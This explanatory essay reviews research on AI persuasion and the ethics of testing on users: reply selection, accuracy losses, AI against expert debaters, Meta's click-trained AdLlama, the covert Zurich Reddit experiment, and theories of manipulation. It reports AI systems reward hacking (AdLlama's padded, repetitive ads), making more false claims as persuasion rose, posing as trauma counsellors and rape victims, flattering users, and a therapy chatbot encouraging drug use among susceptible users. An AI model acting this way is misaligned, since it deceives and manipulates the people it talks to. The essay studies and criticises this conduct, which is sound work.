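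Individuals probably differ widely around these averages. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) asked participants for their opinion after every message. About half barely changed their opinion, while the rest shifted a lot early in the conversation and then drifted partway back.

### Training on changed minds

The most successful training method had three steps:

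1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations, along with each participant's opinion before and after.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict how far the participant's opinion would move.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

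Choosing the candidate reply with the highest predicted opinion change is the same method Chai used to keep people chatting, except that Chai's reward was engagement. It leaves the persuading model unchanged, so it can only help if the candidates differ in persuasiveness. As an invented example, suppose the candidates' true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the predictions correlate with those effects at 0.5. The highest of 12 random draws lies, on average, 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 12 replies will be about 0.5 × 1.63 = 0.8 points more persuasive than an average one. If the candidates vary half as much, the gain is only 0.4 points.

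That may be why the method added 2.32 points for open models from Meta but only 0.63 for commercial models, whose replies tend to be more alike. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion. The table compares reply selection with the other things the researchers varied.

| Change | Gain in points | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
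| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |

Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive, considering how much people have worried about it. The models received participants' opinions and reasons and, in the later studies, details such as age and political party, but no version added more than a point. Telling the model to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, worked worse than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

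The figure for computing power is projected from a trend across all the models. Among commercial models alone, the trend was too uncertain to show whether size mattered. Training after the initial stage can matter more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The March version appears to be the one OpenAI restored after withdrawing its flattering April update. OpenAI's chief executive considered the restored version too sycophantic as well. Flattery may have helped the March version persuade, but the studies did not test this.

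A company or campaign can train a model to persuade at low cost. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that reply selection raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August version of GPT-4o. The small model can run on a laptop, and no company can withdraw it from someone who misuses it.

### More claims and less accuracy

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims. When told to use facts and evidence, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Because the researchers assigned instructions at random, this is good evidence that telling a model to use facts and evidence makes it more persuasive. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims is the reason,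 because an instruction also changes other things about what the model writes.

To measure accuracy, the researchers had another version of GPT-4o search the web and score 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. It scored 81% of them above 50, which counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). Accuracy usually fell where persuasion rose. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The table gives the changes from training in percentage points.

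| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training. It was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A participant would therefore receive roughly seven inaccurate claims instead of one, but also about 16 accurate ones instead of five.

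A more persuasive model is not always less accurate. Among open models that the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

### Whether false claims persuade better

Two explanations fit these results. False claims might be more persuasive than true ones, perhaps because a model can invent a statistic that fits its argument exactly. Or a model that makes more claims may get more of them wrong, without the false claims being any more persuasive than the true ones.

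The evidence favours the second explanation. In one test, the researchers told a large open model to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasive effect did not rise (−0.73 points, p = .157). Conditions with more false claims also did not persuade better once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. But the first test was weak, because the instruction led to only one more false claim in every 40.

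The studies show that inaccuracy and persuasion rose together, but they give no good evidence that inaccuracy itself persuades. Still, false claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. In the comparison with human experts described below, both were about equally associated with opinion change. The share of false claims a person heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05). If the audience can't spot false claims, training that rewards only persuasion does little to discourage them.

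Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions with known answers. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one with a record of being wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants had not learned which assistant to believe.

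Arguing for the truth helped only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. The researchers deliberately chose hard two-option questions, which a pilot group got right only 47% of the time, so people may do better on subjects they know. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

### Against expert persuaders

Until recently, it was unclear whether AI persuades better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found no consistent difference. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared newer models with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four preregistered experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, had no special persuasion training, only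 instructions based on what had worked best before.

In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten political stances by text with either a person or an AI, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. All the human persuaders except the randomly chosen members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

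| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The table's last column understates how much coaching narrowed the AI's lead, because the figure for coached debaters comes from a different analysis. In that analysis, the lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after.

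The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the result doesn't show which mattered most.

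The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what participants gave.

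The result covers only paid volunteers exchanging text with strangers. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared material or start typing before their partner had replied, which added to the AI's speed advantage. People may also be more persuasive face to face or with someone who already trusts them. Still, the AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders on all ten issues, and no individual persuader reliably outperformed it.

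### Advertising text trained on clicks

Companies already train models on clicks, a simpler sign of persuasion. Meta, which owns Facebook, offers a tool that suggests variations of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser picks which to use. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a model called AdLlama to write variations that get more clicks.

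Advertisers had often tested several texts with the same picture and audience. From these past ads, the researchers made about 7 million pairs and marked the text with the higher click rate as the better one. They then trained a reward model to give each text a score *r*, so that

probability that text A gets the higher click rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Two texts with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being the better one, and a lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring text's chance to about 73%. On pairs outside its training data, the reward model picked the better text only about 57% of the time. Reinforcement learning can use this weak signal because training repeats the comparison many times. Unlike the reply selection in the political studies, this training changed the writing model itself.

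The training also produced reward hacking. The model began to write longer texts, so the researchers penalised length. When training went on too long, the score kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant, so the researchers used a second reward model and a small number of human ratings to choose an earlier version.

In early 2024, Meta ran a ten-week A/B test with 34,849 American advertisers and about 640,000 ad variations. Half of the advertisers got AdLlama and half got a model trained only to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7% (p = .03), from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations. Meta's system shows the variations that perform best, so part of the gain may come from having more texts to choose from.

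Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues call this a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they measured neither sales nor profit. They acknowledge that they used clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to measure as precisely. They also did not report whether the ads were true or buyers were satisfied. In an invented example, an honest ad for a bookshop gets 31 clicks per 1,000 views, and 10% of those clicks lead to a purchase, for 3.1 sales. An exaggerated ad gets 33 clicks, but only 8% lead to a purchase, for 2.6 sales. Training on clicks would favour the exaggerated ad, which wastes readers' time and earns the bookshop less.

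### What to measure besides persuasion

Persuasion is often useful. The AI that outperformed the canvassers raised more money for children in need, and an ad that gets more clicks may help people find a shop they like. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chatbot talked people out of believing conspiracy theories. They point out that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so a persuasive AI could leave people better informed if it was more accurate than what they would otherwise hear.

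That is a good reason not to treat every gain in persuasion as harm. But the same methods work for false beliefs, so a persuasion score alone isn't enough to determine whether a gain is harmful. The researchers also cite an experiment in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories.

Where the right answer is known, researchers can have the model argue for it with some people and against it with others. Suppose, as an invented example, that one model moves people 10 points towards true statements and 4 points towards false ones, while a second moves them 12 points either way. The second is more persuasive, but people who talk to it show no discrimination. If a model argues for the truth in a share *q* of conversations, the average movement towards the truth is

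first model: 10*q* − 4(1 − *q*) = 14*q* − 4

second model: 12*q* − 12(1 − *q*) = 24*q* − 12

The second model does more good only if *q* is above 80%. A developer who measured only persuasion would choose it regardless of *q*.

Political questions often have no right answer, but the claims made in arguing about them can be true or false. Researchers can check those claims and quiz participants on the relevant facts, including ones the model left out, since a model can mislead people with true but one-sided information. For advertising, Meta could compare refunds and complaints as well as clicks, and ask buyers a few weeks later whether the product was what the ad led them to expect.

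## Experiments on people who were not asked

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI-written arguments on people who, unlike Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, had not agreed to take part in a study. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. The researchers posted AI-written replies from accounts that looked like those of ordinary members and counted the deltas these replies received.

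### What the AI accounts did

The researchers' anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, which the software assigned to posts at random. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalised replies, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views. The third kind came from a model trained on past replies that had earned deltas. In each case, the software wrote 16 candidate replies, a language model chose one through a knockout tournament, and the account posted it after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes.

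According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent, so it should "not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns".

| Reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
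| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Trained on past successes | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The difference between personalised and generic replies could easily be due to chance. Profiling people from their posting history was among the most intrusive parts of the experiment, and it had no detectable benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that personal information added little.

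The comparison with human members is weaker than it looks in the table, because the researchers randomised only the AI replies. Members chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in, whereas the software posted the best of 16 attempts and skipped posts that needed recent knowledge. The researchers also excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered, because those posts were later deleted. They checked that faster replies did not explain the AI's lead. But a delta records only what someone thought at the time, and nobody later asked the people who wrote the posts whether their opinions had really changed.

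The AI accounts could also lie about who they were. The forum's moderators listed accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. In 657 of them, or 43%, the AI claimed an identity in the first person, ranging from a political label to a profession or a traumatic experience. The archive doesn't show which kind of reply each comment was, so it can't be used to establish whether the invented identities earned more deltas. The researchers who ran the experiment said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful, so they had evidently accepted these claims.

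### What the ethics committee reviewed

The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but a university spokesperson described less than full approval to 404 Media. The committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers did not follow all of it: they broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments.

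The researchers also changed the experiment after the review. According to the moderators' announcement, preserved in the AI Incident Database as *META* (2025), the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values. The researchers switched to personalised arguments and a specially trained model without going back to the committee.

The researchers told the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators, who say they would have refused permission, filed a complaint and told the forum's members on 26 April. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced legal demands. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish. They also permanently stopped using the data, according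 to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. By then the draft was circulating, and people still quote its results.

In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers argue that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Secrecy may have made the study more realistic, since paid participants who know they are in a study may respond differently from people defending opinions they chose to post. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, and said they often help researchers who ask first. Large studies with consent have since measured AI persuasion more precisely. The secret experiment added some evidence that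 AI arguments also work outside the laboratory, which seems a small benefit given the deception.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst sets out when researchers may skip consent. The study should carry only the risks of daily life, the question should be impossible to answer any other way, and the knowledge should be valuable enough to justify the loss of consent. The researchers must also tell participants about the study as soon as possible, explain why they did not ask, and let them withdraw their data. For research in a community, Hurst also calls for permission from whoever looks after it, as a researcher would ask a school before studying its pupils.

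By these standards, the Reddit experiment fails on permission and probably on risk. Hurst thinks the invented trauma therapist would have kept the study from counting as low-risk, but admits that an ethics committee might not have foreseen such a persona. Permission from the moderators matters because the harm extended beyond the people who received replies. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could work if they didn't.

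### Facebook's experiment on moods

Facebook had caused a similar dispute in 2014, when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, the company changed the news feeds of 689,003 users to find out whether emotions spread between friends. It hid some posts with positive words from one group and some with negative words from another. Depending on the user, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden whenever the feed loaded. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

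Users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 words, and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the affected group would score lower than one from the control group about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Word counts are also a rough measure of mood. Kramer and colleagues argued that even tiny effects matter on a network as large as Facebook, but if so, the possible harm is also harder to dismiss. An average this small could hide a larger effect on a few people who were already depressed.

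The paper stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. This is a very loose use of the term, because the policy did not describe the experiment or offer a way to decline it, and Facebook did not add "research" to its listed uses of data until four months after the experiment. The journal later published an expression of concern that the study may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. Senator Mark Warner asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate (Augusta Free Press, *Senators introduce bill to ban manipulative dark patterns*).

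### Is comparing worse than imposing?

A better defense of Facebook than its terms of service was that the company already chose which posts people saw without knowing how those choices affected them. If it had hidden more of the negative posts from everyone, few people would have called that an experiment or demanded consent. The bioethicist and lawyer Michelle Meyer made this case in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), arguing that people wrongly see comparing versions as the risky part and overlook the risk of giving everyone one untested version.

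Suppose an app has a million users, and a new wording of its advice would lead an extra 1% of them into a bad decision each week. Giving everyone the new wording would cause 10,000 extra bad decisions a week until someone noticed. Testing it first on 100,000 people for two weeks would cause 2,000 in total, and the company could then stop. NYU Langone did something similar on a small scale when it ran a randomised test of its flu alert and found that a promising new text made no detectable difference.

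This argument assumes that the company measures bad decisions. If it measures only acceptance, the harmful wording may score higher in the test, and the company will give it to everyone with more confidence than before. The argument also applies only to versions that the company could have justified giving to all its users. Nobody would have defended filling r/changemyview with invented rape survivors as ordinary policy, so the Zurich researchers can't say they were just comparing two acceptable ways of running a forum.

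Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested how people react to such comparisons in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety steps. Participants rated how appropriate it was for the director to print the steps on doctors' badges, to put up posters, or to assign patients at random to one method or the other and compare the results, with each group reading only one version. Across 16 studies with 5,873 people, on subjects from health care to self-driving cars, participants often judged the experiment inappropriate even though people found either policy acceptable when it applied to everyone.

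The effect persisted when there was no reason to prefer either policy, and when chance determined what people received even without an experiment. Some participants thought that imposing a policy on half of a population required consent but imposing it on everyone did not. Others assumed that experts already knew, or ought to know, what worked. Neither belief explained the whole effect.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied that the result could arise even if nobody disliked experiments. Suppose half of the participants rate badges 5 out of 5 and posters 2, while the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 3.5. If everyone judges the experiment by the policy they like less, it averages 2, although nobody has marked it down for being an experiment. In their own studies of corporate experiments, reported in *Critical Condition* (2020), people objected to an experiment no more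 than to the worst policy it tested.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked the same people to rate two policies and the experiment comparing them. In five studies with 1,955 participants, people often disapproved of the experiment despite approving of both policies. This is good evidence that some people object to the comparison itself. But *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis, 2023) did not find a general aversion in new samples. The reaction seems to be real in some people and some scenarios, so a company should not assume that its users have it or that they don't.

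None of these surveys settles whether a test needs consent, because people may object to a harmless comparison out of habit or accept an A/B test they would reject if they knew what it measured.

### Consent to a test that keeps changing

An ordinary A/B test has a fixed number of versions, so a company could describe them all before it starts. Cursor can release a new version of its coding agent every five hours, so a week after agreeing to a test, someone could be using a version more than 30 releases newer. The Zurich researchers made only one major change after their ethics review, but it was enough to make the committee's opinion out of date.

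A learning system also treats people differently according to how they and others respond. The navigation app's bandit, for example, shows later drivers the more successful wording more often. Developers can disclose this in a consent form, but they can't disclose what the system will learn about each person, because they don't know yet. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to encourage drug use among the users who would reward it, which no developer could have disclosed in advance.

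Full disclosure can also spoil the measurement. If a company tells drivers it is testing whether a confident tone makes them obey its app, many will examine the app's advice more carefully than usual. The company would then learn only how drivers respond to a confident tone after being warned about it.

Developers could instead ask users to consent to a set of limits, stating which features the system may vary, which personal data it may use, what counts as success and what would make the developers stop. A driver might agree to changes in the tone and length of the advice but not to false statements or guesses about their health. The system could then change many times within those limits, but the developers would have to ask again before going beyond them.

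### Ways of asking

The weakest option is a general notice that the service runs experiments. It takes almost no effort and doesn't affect the results, but most people won't read it, and those who do still won't know when they are in a test. It seems adequate for comparing two accurate wordings of a routine reminder. It would not have been enough on Reddit, where members had good reason to think they were arguing with people.

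Opt-in panels, such as the volunteers OpenAI promised to use for testing some models before launch, limit experiments to people who have consented. But volunteers are seldom typical users, so a panel may miss the small minority whom a system could harm most.

Researchers who need some secrecy often tell participants part of the truth and explain the rest in a debriefing. Recent chatbot studies show how much researchers can disclose. Moore and colleagues obtained consent and warned participants about contentious content, but revealed only afterwards that the persuader was a language model. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants learned the study's purpose, procedures and risks beforehand. Afterwards, the researchers told them whether their persuader had been a person or an AI, and gave them the quiz answers that were known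 by then.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) involved a greater risk, because the chatbot argued for claims that could be false. The researchers did not hide that it was an AI, and their consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate. Everyone whose chatbot promoted a conspiracy theory had to complete a debriefing that corrected it before leaving. The chatbot persuaded people despite the warning, which is evidence that such research does not require complete secrecy, though the warning may have reduced the effect.

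*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, told participants that some scenarios might mislead them or play on their emotions. Participants could skip any scenario, but all of them read every one. This is a sensible way to learn what people think of manipulation. It would be a poor way to find out how often they notice it in everyday use, because the warning prompted them to look for it.

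Such studies have also become easier to run. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) describes a free tool that places a chatbot inside an ordinary online survey and can vary the chatbot's instructions between participants. The same survey can include a consent form at the start and a debriefing at the end. A company testing a live product has more trouble debriefing users, because someone who got bad advice may have acted on it and closed the app before the test ends.

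An opt-out lets people object while keeping everyone who does nothing in the study. The results are therefore closer to those for ordinary users than a volunteer panel's would be, but the choice is meaningful only if people know about the test and can easily leave it. Hurst's opt-out lets people refuse the use of their data after the study. This respects those who don't want to contribute to the research, but it can't undo their having confided in a false trauma counsellor. An opt-out afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for asking first when the test itself could cause harm.

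Independent review can protect people who don't understand the risks or never read the notice, and reviewers can see details that participants can't. The Zurich case shows how little review achieves when the reviewers' advice is optional and nobody checks for later changes. A system that keeps learning would need more than a review of one sample of its messages before launch. Reviewers would need to approve its limits and its reward, receive regular reports on harm, and have the power to stop it.

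Whether a company should ask people before testing on them should depend mainly on what the test could do to them. A general notice and an easy opt-out seem reasonable for changes in length or layout. Companies should ask first when a test uses false claims or sensitive personal details, or deliberately makes advice worse, even if asking makes the result less precise.

### American rules and the DETOUR Act

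US law leaves most decisions about these experiments to the companies. The main federal rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule, cover studies that federal agencies conduct or fund. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for trials of the products it regulates, such as drugs and medical devices. A test of a chatbot's wording that a company funds itself usually falls under neither set of rules. Some states go further. Maryland, for example, applies the federal rules to all research on people there.

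The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so a test meant only to improve one product may not count, even if it treats users the same way a research study would. Universities usually review their own researchers' work, but work done with companies can go unreviewed. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that the Facebook study did not need its review because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock had seen only the results.

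Even under the Common Rule, a review board can waive consent on terms close to Hurst's. The study must pose no more than minimal risk, be impracticable without the waiver, and not adversely affect participants' rights or welfare. Researchers must also inform participants afterwards where appropriate.

Senator Warner and colleagues tried to extend some of these protections to large online companies. Their first bill, in 2019, defined behavioural research to include the study of "overt or observable actions". Under that definition, a large company would probably have needed consent for an ordinary test of which wording people follow. General terms of service would not have counted as consent, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The DETOUR Act* (2019).

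The later version, the U.S. Congress' *DETOUR Act* (2023), was much narrower. It applied to services with more than 100 million users in a 30-day period, and only to behavioural experiments designed to "alter or manipulate the emotions of users". For those experiments, a company would have had to:

- get each user's express consent after a clear description of the experiment, with no consent possible from anyone under 17
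- tell affected users the general purpose at least every 90 days, and publicly disclose experiments meant to increase engagement or sales
- let users withdraw later, and delete data collected without consent or stop the research
- set up an independent review board with the power to reject experiments, and register its members, their pay and their conflicts of interest with the FTC

These rules would have covered Facebook's mood experiment. They would not have covered the Reddit experiment, because the University of Zurich does not run a large online service and its researchers wanted to change opinions. They also would not have covered a test of whether a confident tone increases acceptance, unless the company designed it to work on users' emotions. The test of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update is harder to classify. Flattery affects how people feel, but OpenAI could have said it was only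 testing which version users preferred.

The bill died without becoming law on 3 January 2025, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. A newer bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, would restrict some experiments on minors. The House of Representatives passed it on 29 June 2026, and it was still in the Senate in early August. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), one part of the bill, the SPY Kids Act, would stop the platforms it covers from conducting market or product research on users they know are minors, with limited exceptions. The version that the SPY Kids Act's sponsors introduced as a separate bill banned such research on children and limited it for teenagers.

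"Product-focused research" could cover many A/B tests, including ones that measure whether users accept advice and have nothing to do with emotions. The ban would be hard to enforce, because regulators would have to show that a company knew a user was a minor or deliberately avoided finding out. It would also still allow companies to run the same tests on adults without asking them.

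## When tested presentation becomes manipulation

Even if everyone in a test agreed to take part, the winning version may not be a fair way to influence the people who see it later. Suppose a navigation app warns drivers, "Flooding reported ahead. Consider another route," and 50% turn round. After testing several versions, the developer keeps "The road ahead is under water. Turn round now," and 80% turn round. The road really is under water, and few people would object to the new wording, although the developer chose it only because it made more drivers turn round.

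Small changes would make the warning much harder to defend. The app could add a countdown, "60 seconds left to turn", even though drivers can turn anywhere in the next mile. It could mention that someone drowned on this road in 1968, which is true but tells drivers little about tonight. It could learn which drivers are nervous and mention the drowning only to them. Or it could keep the original warning but send drivers on a detour past a restaurant that pays for the traffic. Philosophers disagree about what makes changes like these manipulative.

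### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that manipulation is hidden influence that steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. This separates it from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly takes away the acceptable alternatives. It also explains why people feel wronged when they discover they were manipulated, even if they lost nothing. They thought the decision was their own, so they had no chance to resist. The paid detour fits this account well.

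Open emotional pressure is a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. A companion chatbot might tell a user who is about to log off that it will be lonely all night. The user may see exactly what the message is for, but feel guilty and stay anyway. Most people would call that manipulative. A defender of the view could reply that the influence is still hidden because the user doesn't fully understand why the message works. By that standard, almost all influence is hidden. For example, drivers don't know why "under water" moves them more than "flooding reported".

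Other philosophers look at what the influence does to a person's reasoning. On the simplest version of this view, manipulation bypasses reasoning. That explains why the lonely chatbot is manipulative, since a guilt trip can work even on someone who recognises it. But it would also wrongly count a large red warning as manipulation, because the warning catches a driver's eye before any reasoning starts. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) offers a narrower version, in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions worse than they should be. A driver approaching deep water ought to be alarmed, so a warning that causes alarm corrects the driver's state of mind. The false countdown is manipulative on this version because it makes people feel more hurried than the situation warrants.

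This is probably the most useful account for a designer, who can use it to check whether a wording brings people's fear, hurry or confidence closer to what the facts warrant. But it handles selective truth poorly. An investment assistant could give a customer ten true reasons to buy its owner's fund and leave out the high fees. The customer weighs all ten correctly and buys, yet the assistant has rigged the evidence. Noggle could fairly reply that the customer wrongly believes the list is balanced, but then the account again depends on what the manipulator hides.

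Carroll and colleagues wrote *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) with machines in mind. They organise the earlier ideas around four features:

- incentive, meaning that the system gets more reward if it changes the person
- intent, meaning that it behaves as though it were pursuing that change
- covertness, meaning that the person is unaware of the influence
- harm, meaning that the person ends up worse off

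Their own definition uses the first three and leaves out harm. Its great advantage is that investigators can look for each feature in a system's behaviour and training without first deciding whether the system has a mind. They can also describe partial cases instead of arguing over a single label.

The honest flood warning is a hard case for this definition. If an algorithm chose the wording, it had an incentive to make drivers turn round and kept the words that did so, and the drivers don't know about the test. The warning arguably has all three features, yet it is hard to see what is wrong with it. The definition correctly excludes the warning only if "covert" means more than "unannounced".

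### Selection without intention

A bandit algorithm has no model of what a driver is. If it selects the false countdown, it does so because the countdown earned more reward. One could therefore say that it manipulates nobody, just as fog doesn't manipulate a driver who misses a bend.

The comparison with fog leaves out selection. The countdown stays on the screen because it works on people, while fog's thickness doesn't depend on whether it misleads anyone. Some orchids are a better comparison. They look so much like female bees that males try to mate with them and spread the pollen. The resemblance exists because it fools bees, though nobody planned it. Selecting wordings by their results can likewise give a wording the function of fooling people, even if nobody intended it.

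Developers can test this by retraining the app, rewarding it only when turning round was the right decision. If the countdown disappears, it had probably persisted because it rushed drivers. If it stays, the model may have copied the habit from its training text.

A system can manipulate users without intending to, but that doesn't mean the system is to blame. A developer runs little risk of manipulating users by letting a bandit algorithm choose among ten honest warnings. The risk is greater if the developer lets a language model write anything and rewards it only for acceptance, because the model is then trained to find whatever gets users to accept the advice, honest or not. The chatbots trained on simulated users learned to single out the susceptible ones without being told to. If a developer sees that a false countdown won the test and decides to keep it, the developer intends the manipulation.

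### Nudges and the disclosure test

Some influence is unavoidable, because a cafeteria has to put some food first and a warning has to use some words. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend presenting choices in ways that predictably change behaviour, as long as nobody removes an option or makes it much more expensive. If the presentation will affect people anyway, it may as well help them, and they remain free to choose otherwise.

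This is a good answer to anyone who thinks developers should never influence users, but it works less well for systems that learn about individuals. A cafeteria must display its food in some order, but it doesn't have to find out which customers can't resist cake at eye level. The freedom to refuse also gives less protection to people the system picks out because they seldom refuse.

Following the philosopher John Rawls, Thaler and Sunstein add that a government should not use a nudge that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. For tested presentation, this suggests asking whether the method would still work if users knew about it, and whether the developer would still defend it. The flood warning passes both tests, since telling drivers "we use these words because more people then avoided flooded roads" gives them no reason to ignore it. The countdown fails both once users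 learn that the deadline isn't real. The exaggerated confidence figures that improved people's decisions in experiments are harder to judge, because disclosure would probably weaken their effect, but their designers could point to better results.

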